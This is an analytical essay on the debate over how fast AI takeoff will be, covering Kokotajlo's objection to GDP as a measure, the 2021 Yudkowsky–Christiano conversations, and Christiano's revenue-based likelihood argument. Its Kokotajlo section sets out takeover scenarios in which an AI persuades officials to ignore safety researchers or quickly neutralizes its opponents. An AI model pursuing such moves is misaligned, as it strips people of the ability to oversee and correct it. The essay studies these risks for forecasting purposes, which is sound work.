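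### How rare jumps have been

Christiano relied on a general impression that technologies improve gradually. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, had tried to check this against history. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), published the day before his essay, measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it equaled. Chess program ratings, for instance, jumped by a little over five years of progress in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years were rare on measures that people naturally care about. The group had verified about five, including nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors and rocket cars, and knew of several other likely cases.

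The group then examined eleven arguments that AGI would be an exception. It found none convincing but considered the question open. For example, it replied to the argument from self-improvement that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else, so someone would have to show why this one was different.

Two of the eleven arguments bear directly on whether AI would earn much before a jump. One is that a machine needs every skill a job requires before it can replace the person doing it. A driverless car that handles everything except bicycles cannot go on the road alone. AI might therefore have little value until it acquired the last missing skill, by which time it would be far better than people at the others. AI Impacts replied that machines can be useful before they can replace people, since they can help with part of a job, as computers already help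 drivers navigate. The group acknowledged that this isn't always possible. If a computer can drive very fast but not safely, a human driver can't make use of its speed. How much AI earns before AGI therefore depends partly on how many jobs people and machines can share.

The other argument is that steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in value, as when boats gradually improve until one can reach the next island. The group answered with an imaginary gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 meters per second. Manufacturers who knew this would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Customers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so its value for money would hardly jump even though its speed did. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since their explosive power per kilogram jumped enormously but it is not obvious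 that their cost-effectiveness did.

This answer works only if people can see the threshold in advance. A manufacturer who doesn't know that 500 meters per second matters has no reason to spend more to reach it, so the first gun past the threshold will be unexpectedly good value for its price. Those who expect sudden takeoff typically think that researchers won't know which design is crucial. The historical record is still a reason to start with a low probability of a jump, but the list of cases was short and unfinished, and it can't show whether AGI is a case like nuclear weapons.

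### Kokotajlo's case against output as the measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objected to the test itself in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He cared about the "point of no return", the day on which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, though in practice he expected their influence to shrink gradually. He argued that this point could easily come years before AI sped up the growth of world output, although it might also come at the same time or later.

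Faster growth and the loss of control would both be effects of advances in AI, but they might require different AI abilities, and each would follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar. Kokotajlo compared forecasting AI from economic growth to forecasting fossil fuel use from the world's temperature, which changes only after people burn the fuel.

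A takeover might require less than an economic boom does. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a single copy could be the power behind a political faction. Speeding up the economy means designing and testing products, building factories and competing with established firms, all of which takes years, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. If only a small group of researchers is trying to stop it, an AI might not even need to conquer anything, only to persuade those in power to keep ignoring the researchers.

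In other scenarios, AI never acts on its own. A company or government that dismisses the risks could use its latest systems to win the argument against its critics. Persuasion tools could damage public reasoning so badly that people can no longer solve the problem. Superpowers in a cold war could keep their best AI off the market, so that growth stays normal while the technology advances quickly. Destruction may also be easier than growth. Kokotajlo thought dozens of governments and other groups could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could make the world economy grow faster. Finally, AI research tools might improve so quickly that by the time one generation had raised growth above 3% a year, a much later one would already be dangerous.

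Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans. He thought it was fairly clear by then whose culture would dominate the world. Yet world output was still growing on its ancient trend, and growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. Christiano had compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. By that precedent, such a takeoff could include conquests before growth speeds up. One case cannot show how often power shifts first, and Kokotajlo himself warned against relying on it. Christiano objected to the precedent, and Kokotajlo took the objection seriously.

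For takeoff speed, he proposed five other measures, all applied to the period just before the point of no return:

- whether smaller failures give warning;
- how much the leading AI systems differ from one another;
- how worried people are about AI;
- how many projects are near the front;
- how strange and fast-changing the world has become.

These are hard to measure, but they describe what makes a gradual takeoff easier to survive. A takeoff can be gradual by all of these measures and still fail the four-year test. In Kokotajlo's example, firms take several years to adopt new AI widely. Everybody is alarmed by the "incredibly profitable applications of weaker AI systems", many projects are competing, and there have been plenty of warnings. Then AGI arrives and quickly neutralizes its opponents. By the time the older inventions would have raised economic growth, AI research has exploded,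 and growth jumps from 3% to 300% with no period at 30% in between.

His other example has the opposite result. A government takes over the country's main computing centers and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking. The AGI is clever enough to get past its opponents but too expensive to change the economy much. Growth then rises slowly, because acquiring more computing power takes time and some restrictions on the AGI remain. World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so this counts as a slow takeoff under the test even though control was lost suddenly.

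Kokotajlo's argument weakens inferences from economic output in either direction. For example, he rejected the claim that AI able to transform the economy must be more than five years away if AI isn't already raising growth. But his argument doesn't make the discontinuity view more likely. His first example combines a gradual buildup and a large AI industry with a sudden jump in growth, so someone in that world could not tell from the industry's profits how the takeoff would end.

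Christiano discussed the essay with Kokotajlo and continued to expect growth to rise before the point of no return, partly because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Firms could therefore deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. This argument depends on whether firms could adopt the system in that time, which neither man had measured.

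### Steady growth in AI, sudden growth in output

Output can also seem to jump when AI has been growing at a constant rate all along, because AI starts as a small share of the economy. This can happen without a takeover or a delay in adoption.

Suppose that everything except AI produces $100 trillion a year and grows by 3% a year. AI produces $0.1 trillion a year, and its output adds to the rest. The table compares a world in which AI's output triples with one in which it grows fivefold every year. Amounts are in trillions of dollars, and all the figures are invented.

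| Year | AI, tripling | World output | Growth | AI, fivefold | World output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100.1 | | 0.1 | 100.1 | |
| 1 | 0.3 | 103.3 | 3% | 0.5 | 103.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 107.0 | 4% | 2.5 | 108.6 | 5% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 112.0 | 5% | 12.5 | 121.8 | 12% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 120.7 | 8% | 62.5 | 175.1 | 44% |
| 5 | 24.3 | 140.2 | 16% | 312.5 | 428.4 | 145% |
| 6 | 72.9 | 192.3 | 37% | | | |
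| 7 | 218.7 | 341.7 | 78% | | | |
| 8 | 656.1 | 782.8 | 129% | | | |

If AI triples every year, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. World output first doubles within a single year in year 8, after roughly tripling over the previous four years. If AI grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling comes in year 5, after output has grown by only 75% over the previous four years. That counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI grew at a constant rate throughout. With these figures, the dividing line is AI growth of about 3.2 times a year.

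In both worlds, AI produces trillions of dollars before growth looks unusual. In the tripling world, growth is 5% when the AI sector is at $2.7 trillion, and the world economy has grown that fast before without AI.

The simple sum leaves out how AI makes people more productive. If a programmer and an AI assistant produce more together than they would separately, output rises earlier and the takeoff looks more gradual. When a critic later put the small-sector argument to him, Christiano gave this as a major reason to expect a slower takeoff than the sum implies. The critic thought the effect was small enough to ignore.

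Christiano nevertheless raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as his own test defines it, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. He now put almost all of that probability on futures close to the dividing line, and he put the chance of a truly abrupt leap below 10%. If the world had then failed his four-year test, he would no longer have taken that as strong support for the kind of jump Yudkowsky expected.

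## 2021: what Yudkowsky said when pressed for predictions

In 2018 Christiano described his opponents' expectations without naming anyone. In September 2021 he asked Yudkowsky directly what he expected. They discussed takeoff in an online chat over several days with Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that continues any text it receives, in 2020. Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that writes computer code, was a few weeks old. Yudkowsky gave his answers before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so its sales could not have influenced them.

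Yudkowsky typed quickly and often said how sure he was. Some of his remarks describe what he mainly expected, and others describe only what he would not rule out. The difference matters because he considered it possible that there would be much more AI industry before takeoff than he expected.

### Remarks that support the attribution

Yudkowsky was most definite about world output, which he expected to stay on trend until the world abruptly ended. He reasoned that output is the sum of a huge number of activities, and that a gain in one is soon limited by bottlenecks in others. Cheaper design does little for production if factories, permits and shipping are as slow as before. He thought the trend would break only if an AI could bypass the economy, for instance by building self-replicating machines. In a conversation that month with the researcher Carl Shulman, published as *Shulman and Yudkowsky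 on AI progress* (2021), he called himself the one who expected "business-as-usual in GDP until shortly before the world ends".

He also said GPT-3 had "very few applications" because it was not quite right and not quite complete. He compared it to a self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations, which he called "economically almost worthless". Christiano thought GPT-3's main problem was that it was "really dumb", and that gaps in what it covered mattered much less. If Yudkowsky was right, an AI product would earn almost nothing until someone closed the last gaps, and then its value would leap, whereas if Christiano was right, it would earn more with each smarter version.

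Cotra mentioned programming as a use of AI that was already spreading. Yudkowsky agreed that a much better Codex could matter in many industries, but he suspected that ten times as many programmers "would not lift world GDP much". He added that he could easily be wrong.

Christiano imagined that in the years before takeoff, Google would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip factories would multiply, total investment would reach the trillions, and revenue probably would too. Yudkowsky replied that all this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. This is the closest he came to ruling out a level of AI revenue, but he was reacting to the whole picture, so it is unclear how he would have judged the revenue alone.

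He also softened the remark within minutes. He could imagine a future chatbot that talked hundreds of millions of people into giving away much of their income, which would bring in trillions and attract matching investment, though he said this was not his main expectation. He could also imagine an AI product escaping regulators for long enough to earn a trillion dollars, as he thought Bitcoin had. But he did not expect improvement across the whole economy, which he took to be Christiano's forecast.

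### Remarks that point the other way

Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky would be surprised if, ten years later, AI was "a pretty big deal" but nobody had built AGI. Yudkowsky answered that this would be "mildly but not too surprising." He thought people might get a long way with gradient descent, the method of training a neural network through many small corrections. It works well where a program can practice against itself or where people can collect huge datasets.

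He then listed what they might see by that time. Self-driving cars would have had enough time to win approval in many countries, and there might be a "super Codex". Romantic chatbots might be "a hundred-billion-dollar industry" and the subject of a moral panic. The AI industry as a whole would then be even larger.

A person who finds an outcome only mildly surprising must have thought it had a fair chance of happening. If Yudkowsky's answer indicates how likely he would have considered useful AI before a jump, he belongs nearer the 50% row than the 10% row in the earlier table of likelihood ratios. But he gave no percentage, and the question was partly about how soon AGI would arrive.

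Yudkowsky did not rule out even a break in the trend of world output. Christiano thought that world output would very likely grow by 10% in some year before the end. Yudkowsky at first called this "genuinely hard", then said that gradient descent might find enough separate uses to produce such growth while progress toward AGI stalled. But he said this would sound "much more like Paul's Prophecy is coming true", using "Prophecy" to mean Christiano's forecast. He added that the growth would have to come clearly from the spread of AI, not from a rebound after the pandemic.

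Talking with Shulman, Yudkowsky said his worldview "permits but does not mandate" strangely powerful uses of AI a couple of years before the end. He could picture billions of people using AI every day and creating trillions of dollars of value, but he did not think an outcome that good was more likely than not. He could also easily imagine a world that used enormous numbers of AI chips while its economy stayed "sad".

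Yudkowsky repeatedly said that he knew little about this period, telling Christiano, "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days." He compared AI development to a rocket rising through turbulent air, and his more confident claims were about what happens after it leaves the atmosphere. When Christiano suggested that the rising value of AI companies should surprise him, Yudkowsky replied that he believed Nate Soares, who broadly shared his view, had bought shares in such companies.

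Christiano's attribution therefore fits Yudkowsky's expectations for world output much better than his expectations for revenue. Yudkowsky gave a definite forecast for output. On revenue, he expressed doubts about the products of 2021, made one broad remark about trillions, and described several scenarios in which AI earned a great deal.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Yudkowsky gave three reasons to expect little impact from AI before any takeoff: regulation, a shortage of time and a threshold in ability. These reasons apply to different kinds of AI, and the later evidence is more relevant to some of them than to others.

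His argument about regulation started with vaccines. Scientists could already design one in a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it took years, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. He thought that rules were also the main cost of airplanes and medical technology, and that they largely prevented people from building houses. In his view, slightly clever improvements no longer succeeded in the economy, and only ideas clever enough to get around the rules did. For example, a slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have been as illegal as the original, so somebody had to invent Bitcoin.

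Christiano answered that the first industries to grow would be factories, robots, solar panels, power lines, mining equipment and computers, not housing and medicine. Some governments might forbid such growth, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Cotra added that AI could bring huge gains in areas that customers never see, such as logistics and the design of chips and software.

The most detailed reply is in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, where Shulman went through the American economy by sector.

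| Sector | Shulman's rough size | Why he thought AI could spread there |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | The law already allows robotic factories, and new ones can go to friendly places |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | AI could help with sales and management |
| Restaurants, groceries and hotels | About $1 trillion | Mostly legal to automate orders and stock-keeping |
| Software | Nearly $500 billion | Almost no rules on how firms write it |
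| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | Few rules, and Amazon already uses many robots |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Many regulators welcome cars about as safe as human drivers |

Shulman thought that even in medicine and law, a licensed person could pass on a machine's advice and so serve many more clients. He estimated that large numbers of very charismatic chatbots, doing jobs such as sales and coaching manual workers, could more than double GDP, even after allowing for the tendency of sectors that resist automation to absorb a growing share of spending.

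Yudkowsky called this an endless list of cheerful ingredients, with no indication of "how many teaspoons of disaster to add". He thought the same reasoning, applied at the start of 2020, would have predicted that some countries would let companies build vaccine factories early and sell the vaccines long before the American regulator approved them. Shulman replied that medicines are in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy. He also said that past growth figures already include "a normal rate of insanity and screwups", so forecasts based on them account for it.

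Shulman's list greatly weakens regulation as a reason to expect low revenue. It doesn't prove that AI will transform these sectors, since a sector can be legally open to AI and still slow to adopt it. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He said that if he had to bet on a big jump in some AI product's income, he would choose one from a lightly regulated business, such as Codex or romantic chatbots. Regulation could hold down total output while software companies made a great deal of money.

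### A shortage of time

Yudkowsky also doubted that useful AI would have enough time to change the economy. He imagined how the four-year doubling might happen. Somebody builds an AI that is general enough to be useful almost everywhere but can't improve itself, firms and governments adopt it within a year, and world output doubles over the next four years. He asked what kind of AI this would be, and why nobody managed to build a fully human-level one in those five years.

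Yudkowsky allowed for "a very weird 2-year or 3-month period" in which half-genius systems existed, but he thought governments still would not let them build houses. In another of his examples, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before the car would have received regulators' approval and gone on sale.

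Christiano replied that ordinary self-driving cars would very likely already be on the roads by then, so the company would only need to send them better software. Updating a product already in use avoids much of the delay, because the years of adoption happen with the weaker version. This doesn't help when no weaker version is on the market.

The argument from time covers only AI that is nearly as general as a person. A chess or translation program can earn money for decades without bringing AGI any closer. Shulman thought that AI of broadly human level would lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, which is about as abrupt as many defenders of the discontinuity view expect. He still expected "tons of economic value" earlier, from systems with worse general intelligence but machine advantages such as vast experience. AI could therefore be profitable for a long time before AGI,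 even if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, followed AGI quickly.

### A threshold in ability

The reason most central to Yudkowsky's view is that AI below a certain level may have very little effect, however similar it is to AI above that level. He expected the economy to have little use for AI at the level of a chimpanzee, or later for AI at the level of a "village idiot". He also gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first version was not good enough to replace other methods of finding those shapes, but AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start. He added that neither had changed the world much by 2021.

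Yudkowsky made the same argument about self-improvement using the example of a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out at 0.999 successors per neutron and explodes at 1.001. He was responding to Christiano's 2018 claim that an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it. He said that an almost critical pile did come before the first critical one, but only by an hour. For AI, he guessed that the mediocre stage might last a month, or even an hour.

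Christiano accepted that there is a critical point but expected AI to pass it slowly. He proposed measuring each system by how long it would take to make itself vastly superhuman without human help. If one system could do this in a day, he argued, another could have done it in a month several years earlier, and that slower system would have started the takeoff. His rough guess was that this time might halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so on his guess an AI that needed two hours would arrive about 13 years after one that needed two years, long after the slower AI had finished.

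Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years before the faster one, as it must in order to finish first. Cotra suggested that he and Christiano might differ over how long the first AI able to finish at all would need. A weak enough AI would never finish, so the time it needs is infinite. At some point in the history of AI that time becomes finite, and Yudkowsky expected it to be short from the start, while Christiano expected it to start long and then shrink.

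The arithmetic of the pile doesn't settle this. With 1.0001 successors per neutron, the number of neutrons takes about 23,000 generations to grow tenfold, compared with about 2,300 at 1.001. As Christiano said, a pile that its builders improve in tiny steps must pass through a slow stage before a fast one. The length of the slow stage depends on how quickly the builders move from one figure to the other, which the physics of feedback doesn't determine. For AI, the answer depends on how large the steps in design will be, which neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano could show in 2021.

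Christiano's version of takeoff is still very quick. He imagined AI research doubling the output of AI systems every year while people do most of the work. AI takes over the research when it is about as fast as people, and the next doublings take six months, then three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all the later ones would fit into a single year. He saw no reason for AI to overtake human researchers only once its output was doubling every ten seconds. Yudkowsky didn't accept doubling time as a measure, because he doubted that anyone could quantify the speed of AI progress.

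They also disagreed about where to look for the crucial invention. The Wright brothers' aircraft was a poor machine, and airplanes mattered to travelers only after decades of improvement. On Cotra's reading, Christiano thought AI had already had its equivalent of that first flight, perhaps with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. The long period of improvement remained, in which investment and profits grow together. Yudkowsky thought the equivalent of the first flight was still to come and might happen in a neglected part of the field. In that case, the world could spend "a trillion bucks in what looks like AI R&D" and still be surprised by a prototype developed elsewhere.

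A threshold can therefore mean two things, with different consequences for revenue. If customers have no use for AI until it is nearly complete, as with the 99% self-driving car, AI before takeoff should earn very little, and large sales of faulty AI would be evidence against the idea. If the threshold is only for self-improvement, weaker AI can earn any amount, and its sales are almost no evidence either way. Yudkowsky used both ideas in the same conversations without separating them. Christiano said that Yudkowsky ought to be surprised if AI reached massive economic effects without the "real core of generality", but Yudkowsky called this only mildly surprising.

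### Bensinger's argument against a four-year doubling

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the low odds of a gradual takeoff in another way. In an online discussion of the conversations, a commenter asked what chance Yudkowsky would give to a gradual takeoff, which Christiano put at 70%. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky would give Christiano's four-year doubling "far less than 30%", because so many things had to go right for it to happen:

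- World output must at some point double within a single year.
- It must be technically possible to build AI that can drive a four-year doubling before the world ends.
- That AI must not speed up research enough to bring superintelligence within the four years.
- Superintelligence must not arrive in that time by some other route either.
- Researchers must choose to build the weaker AI before anyone builds superintelligence.
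- People must then use it to pursue many kinds of large economic gain.
- Regulators must let them.

Bensinger warned that he was probably getting details wrong. Yudkowsky answered with one word, "Affirmed."

The argument relies on multiplying the probabilities of seven conditions. If each has an 80% chance of holding given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all seven hold is 21%. At 90% each, it is 48%. The result depends heavily on these figures, and neither Bensinger nor Yudkowsky gave any for the separate conditions. The conditions may also be correlated. For example, if AI improves steadily and every useful advance attracts money, several of them become likely at once. Bensinger acknowledged that broad assumptions like these could satisfy several conditions together, but said Yudkowsky thought such assumptions were unsupported or in conflict with the evidence so far.

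His list also shows that the four-year test is a poor guide to AI revenue. The first condition fails if everyone dies before output doubles in a year, however rich the AI industry has become. The third and fourth fail if useful AI arrives three years before superintelligence and makes trillions of dollars in between. Yudkowsky could therefore be almost certain that the world would fail Christiano's test and still have no firm opinion about AI revenue.

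### The figures each side gave

Christiano was much more willing to give numbers. He expected Codex's value to start below $10 million a year and double every year. Starting from $10 million, that gives $320 million after five years and about $10 billion after ten. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers adopted it everywhere.

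Christiano thought that revenue from AI as a whole could "pretty seamlessly" reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just by redirecting existing research in technology companies. He estimated that around $10 billion a year was spent on AI research and around $100 billion on computer hardware research, and expected such spending to rise into the trillions. He thought that by the time AI took over its own improvement, producing hardware and software and doing the research behind them would make up 10–20% of output, and that building AI able to transform the world might cost about $10 trillion in total.

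Yudkowsky's clearest figures were also about investment. He said that once spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, an observer should begin to think the world looked at least a little like Christiano's. At $10 trillion the evidence would be much stronger. He guessed that this was about 20 times more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, unless he was overestimating how strongly Christiano predicted it. That likelihood ratio, the only one he gave, would move a person from even odds between the two views to 20 to 1 for Christiano's, leaving the discontinuity view with a probability of less than 5%. He would also have conceded a good deal if ordinary, fairly good programmers began to earn $20 million a year.

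Christiano listed signs that would make him think he was living in Yudkowsky's world: AI that looked very capable but added little value, AI that could fully replace programmers while investment in it stayed small, a DeepMind demonstration worth ten times what the company spent on research, and low growth of AI overall. He said his own forecast had AI "rising to absurd levels quite fast", while Yudkowsky's view was consistent with AI staying small.

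If slow industry growth would have favored Yudkowsky, fast growth must favor Christiano at least slightly. But Yudkowsky's view was also compatible with fast growth, so fast growth would count against him less than slow growth would have counted against Christiano.

### Why most of the bets failed

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including the size of industries, wages, robotics, scores on standard tests, and the economic value of language models after two, five or ten years. He was tired of hearing that reality kept surprising people who reasoned as he did, and he wanted Yudkowsky to commit to a prediction of his own. They agreed on almost no bets about economic value.

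One obstacle was that both forecast the near future by extending existing trends. Yudkowsky expected trends to break more often than Christiano did, but he could not say which would break or when. He said he would have had to bet on a whole portfolio of trends. Cotra proposed a basket of tests, so that Yudkowsky could bet that scores on several would rise faster than expected. Yudkowsky worried that Christiano would look at past data, set the odds at the historical rate of surprises, and leave them nothing to disagree about.

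Yudkowsky and Christiano failed to agree on a bet about Codex because they differed over what would surprise each of them. Yudkowsky was willing to consider taking every outcome except Christiano's smooth doubling. Christiano wanted to bet on whether Codex's value would go above or below some figure. A large jump in value would surprise him, but he doubted that a product's failure would surprise him more than it would surprise Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also pointed out that income is a poor measure of value, since competition can keep sellers' earnings low however useful the product is.

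Yudkowsky's expectations about regulation removed much of the remaining difference between the two men's predictions. Christiano had supposed that anyone who expected a world-ending AI to come out of nowhere would also expect products worth $100 billion a year to do so. After the first evening, he concluded that Yudkowsky did not expect this, because Yudkowsky thought regulation and inertia would keep even a very powerful AI from earning much. So they could no longer use sales, the most convenient measure of a technology's importance, to test one view against the other.

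A bet on growth would have been lopsided, because Christiano would win if world output grew by 10% in a year, but Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended first. At another point Yudkowsky said, "I don't think I know numbers." Christiano replied that if they really agreed about everything before the end, neither could claim a better record. That is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's talk of people who had been "caught flatfooted", but it doesn't show that his view of takeoff was wrong.

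Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more clearly about mathematics, where progress did not depend on regulators or customers. Later in 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that by the end of 2025 an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave less than 4%. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

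They also considered whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Christiano put the chance at one in three. Yudkowsky thought it was more likely, mostly because he did not expect the growth, but he wanted a forecast of growth without AI before he would bet at 80%. Even if he had put the chance at 80%, a proof before such growth would favor his view over Christiano's by a likelihood ratio of only 2.4. Christiano said soon afterwards that such a proof would not surprise him much.

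### The statements as tests

The table sets out what each statement is about and which observations would bear on it. Its last two rows are Christiano's.

| Statement | Quantity | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is "business-as-usual" until shortly before the end | Growth of world output | Growth near its old trend while AI becomes far more capable | AI-driven growth of 10% a year, or a four-year doubling |
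| Nearly complete AI is "economically almost worthless" | Revenue of AI with known faults | Few sales until the faults are gone | Large sales of AI that still makes mistakes |
| Ten times as many programmers "would not lift world GDP much" | Effect of cheap programming on output | AI writes most code and output barely changes | Output speeds up as programming becomes cheap |
| Trillions in AI investment and revenue are "pretty darn prohibited" | Yearly investment and revenue | Both level off well below $1 trillion | Both reach the trillions before takeoff |
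| A big impact without AGI by 2031 is "mildly but not too surprising" | AI's importance in the economy | A large AI industry without AGI, though only weakly | Little, since he also allowed for AI staying small |
| 10% growth would look like Christiano's forecast coming true | Growth of world output | Not a prediction, but a sign he accepted in advance | Not applicable |
| $50 billion on one AGI project points slightly to Christiano, and $10 trillion strongly | Investment in a single project | Not a prediction, but a sign he accepted in advance | Not applicable |
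| Codex starts below $10 million a year and doubles yearly | Value of AI programming tools | Steady growth at about that rate | Stagnation, or a leap from almost nothing to billions |
| Computing and AI research reach 10–20% of output before AI takes over its own improvement | Share of output | The share climbs toward that level as AI improves | AI takes over while the share is still small |

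## 2022 to 2024: Christiano's claim that chatbot revenue was evidence, and the replies

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that most people wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a "large impact on the world" to making the world unrecognizable. He thought this would more likely take years than decades, and might take only months. So even the best-known gradualist expected AI to be a huge industry for only a short time before it transformed everything else.

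OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, in November 2022, and language models soon had many paying customers. Christiano argued in a short online note in 2023 that this revenue was already evidence about takeoff. He complained that people who expected a fast takeoff were "not owning the predictions of their view", and said that Yudkowsky in particular had frustrated him. As far as he could tell, the discontinuity view was compatible with almost anything until just before the end, while the gradualist view more or less required the growth that had begun.

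### The calculation

Christiano wanted to compare the two views by AI's annual revenue just before AI becomes powerful enough to double world output every year. He chose revenue because both views imply that AI will have little effect on total output until close to that point, and he wanted evidence sooner. He thought spending on AI might be an even better measure. Revenue depends on whether a company buys an AI service from another firm, which creates revenue, or builds the same service for its own use, which does not.

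On the gradualist view, he said, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the discontinuity view they will earn less, but he did not know how much less. He suggested a range from $10 million, which he associated with "ten people in a basement", to $10 trillion, just short of the gradualist figure. That range covers six factors of ten, and he supposed that the discontinuity view spreads its probability evenly over them. Takeoff is then as likely to begin while AI earns between $10 million and $100 million as while it earns between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The chance that AI reaches a yearly revenue of *R* dollars without a takeoff is

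chance = (13 − log₁₀ R) / 6

where 13 is the logarithm of $10 trillion.

Christiano guessed that large, general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. The base-10 logarithm of a billion is 9, so AI had a 4/6 chance of getting this far without a takeoff under the discontinuity view. If AI was certain to get this far under the gradualist view, the likelihood ratio in that view's favor is 1 divided by 4/6, or 3/2. He expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. He also thought 2023 technology could bring in $10–100 billion a year without further progress or regulatory change.

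When Byrnes, one of the people who replied, questioned the range, Christiano offered to raise its upper end to $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy. The table shows both versions for someone who starts with 90% or 99% confidence in the discontinuity view and considers only the two views.

| AI revenue without a takeoff | Ratio for the gradualist view, range ending at $10 trillion | From 90% | From 99% | Ratio, range ending at $100 trillion | From 90% | From 99% |
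|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 86% | 98.5% | 1.4 | 87% | 98.6% |
| $10 billion | 2 | 82% | 98.0% | 1.75 | 84% | 98.3% |
| $100 billion | 3 | 75% | 97.1% | 2.3 | 79% | 97.7% |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 60% | 94.3% | 3.5 | 72% | 96.6% |

The ratios are cumulative from the bottom of the range, so someone who has already adjusted by a factor of 1.5 at $1 billion should adjust by a further factor of 2 at $100 billion, for a combined factor of 3.

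The ratios assume that a gradual takeoff cannot begin until AI earns tens of trillions of dollars. If a gradualist thought it had a 10% chance of beginning before AI earned $1 trillion, the ratio at that level would be 5.4 instead of 6. The possibility that AI might have stalled matters less, because it lowers the probability of high revenue on both views. If it lowers both by the same proportion, the ratio does not change.

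Christiano expected people to object that revenue could never count in favor of a fast takeoff. He answered with an example in which Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob thinks it will end at a random moment between time 0 and time 1. Every moment that passes without the world ending makes Bob's view less likely. This is fair to Bob because an early end would refute Alice at once.

The same balance holds in the revenue calculation. Someone who starts at 50% for each view should expect a one-in-six chance that takeoff begins before AI earns $1 billion, which would raise their probability for the discontinuity view to 100%. In the other five cases out of six, that probability would fall to 40%. The weighted average is 50%, so the calculation does not favor either view in advance.

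The calculation is weaker in its choice of which systems to count. Christiano admitted that large, general deep learning systems might be the wrong category, though he expected most people in AI safety to agree that these were the systems most like the AI that would eventually transform the world. He later suggested defining the category as systems whose economic value more than doubles when their computing power doubles. Someone who thinks takeoff will come from another kind of AI has no reason to accept this category.

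### Byrnes: a theory can be silent about a quantity

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, was such a person. He expected the world to be completely transformed less than two years after knowledge of how AGI works became widespread. He thought that nobody had yet built even an early form of AGI, and that language models were a different kind of software.

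The discontinuity view did not determine the revenue of such software, so Christiano had treated it as predicting a wide, even spread of possible revenues. Byrnes thought this was invalid. The law of conservation of energy doesn't determine the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, but it would be a mistake to say that the law implicitly predicts a half-life somewhere between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, and then to trust the law less once somebody measures the answer. A physicist who wants the half-life uses other knowledge. Likewise, Byrnes would forecast chatbot sales from what the systems could do and how large their markets were, not from his belief in a fast takeoff.

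Christiano replied that a belief about takeoff must imply something about weaker AI. If AI that falls short of AGI transforms the world first, then takeoff was gradual, whatever AGI does afterwards. Anyone who predicts a sudden jump is therefore also predicting that earlier systems will stay below some level, perhaps $10 trillion a year. Byrnes could be sure both that they would pass $1 trillion and that they would not reach $10 trillion, but then all the evidence against him would come as they grew from the first figure to the second.

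This answer shows that the comparison with physics fails, because conservation of energy is consistent with any half-life, whereas high enough revenue would refute the discontinuity view. But the answer also supports much of Byrnes's point, since an upper limit on revenue doesn't determine how probability is spread below it. The table gives the likelihood ratio for the gradualist view under different spreads, each of which assigns equal probability to every factor of ten in revenue within its range.

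| Levels at which the holder thought takeoff might begin | $1 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |

Christiano's ratio of 3/2 therefore depended on a spread he had supplied himself. He acknowledged that he could not know the correct adjustment for a person who made no prediction. But he said he was trying to find out what was true, so he would keep judging other people's views by his own best understanding of what they implied.

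Christiano also described a version of the discontinuity view to which the argument does not apply. A person might expect AGI very soon for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and also think that no product can spread through the economy that quickly. If Byrnes's median estimate put AGI less than ten years away, he said, that estimate probably accounted for most of their disagreement.

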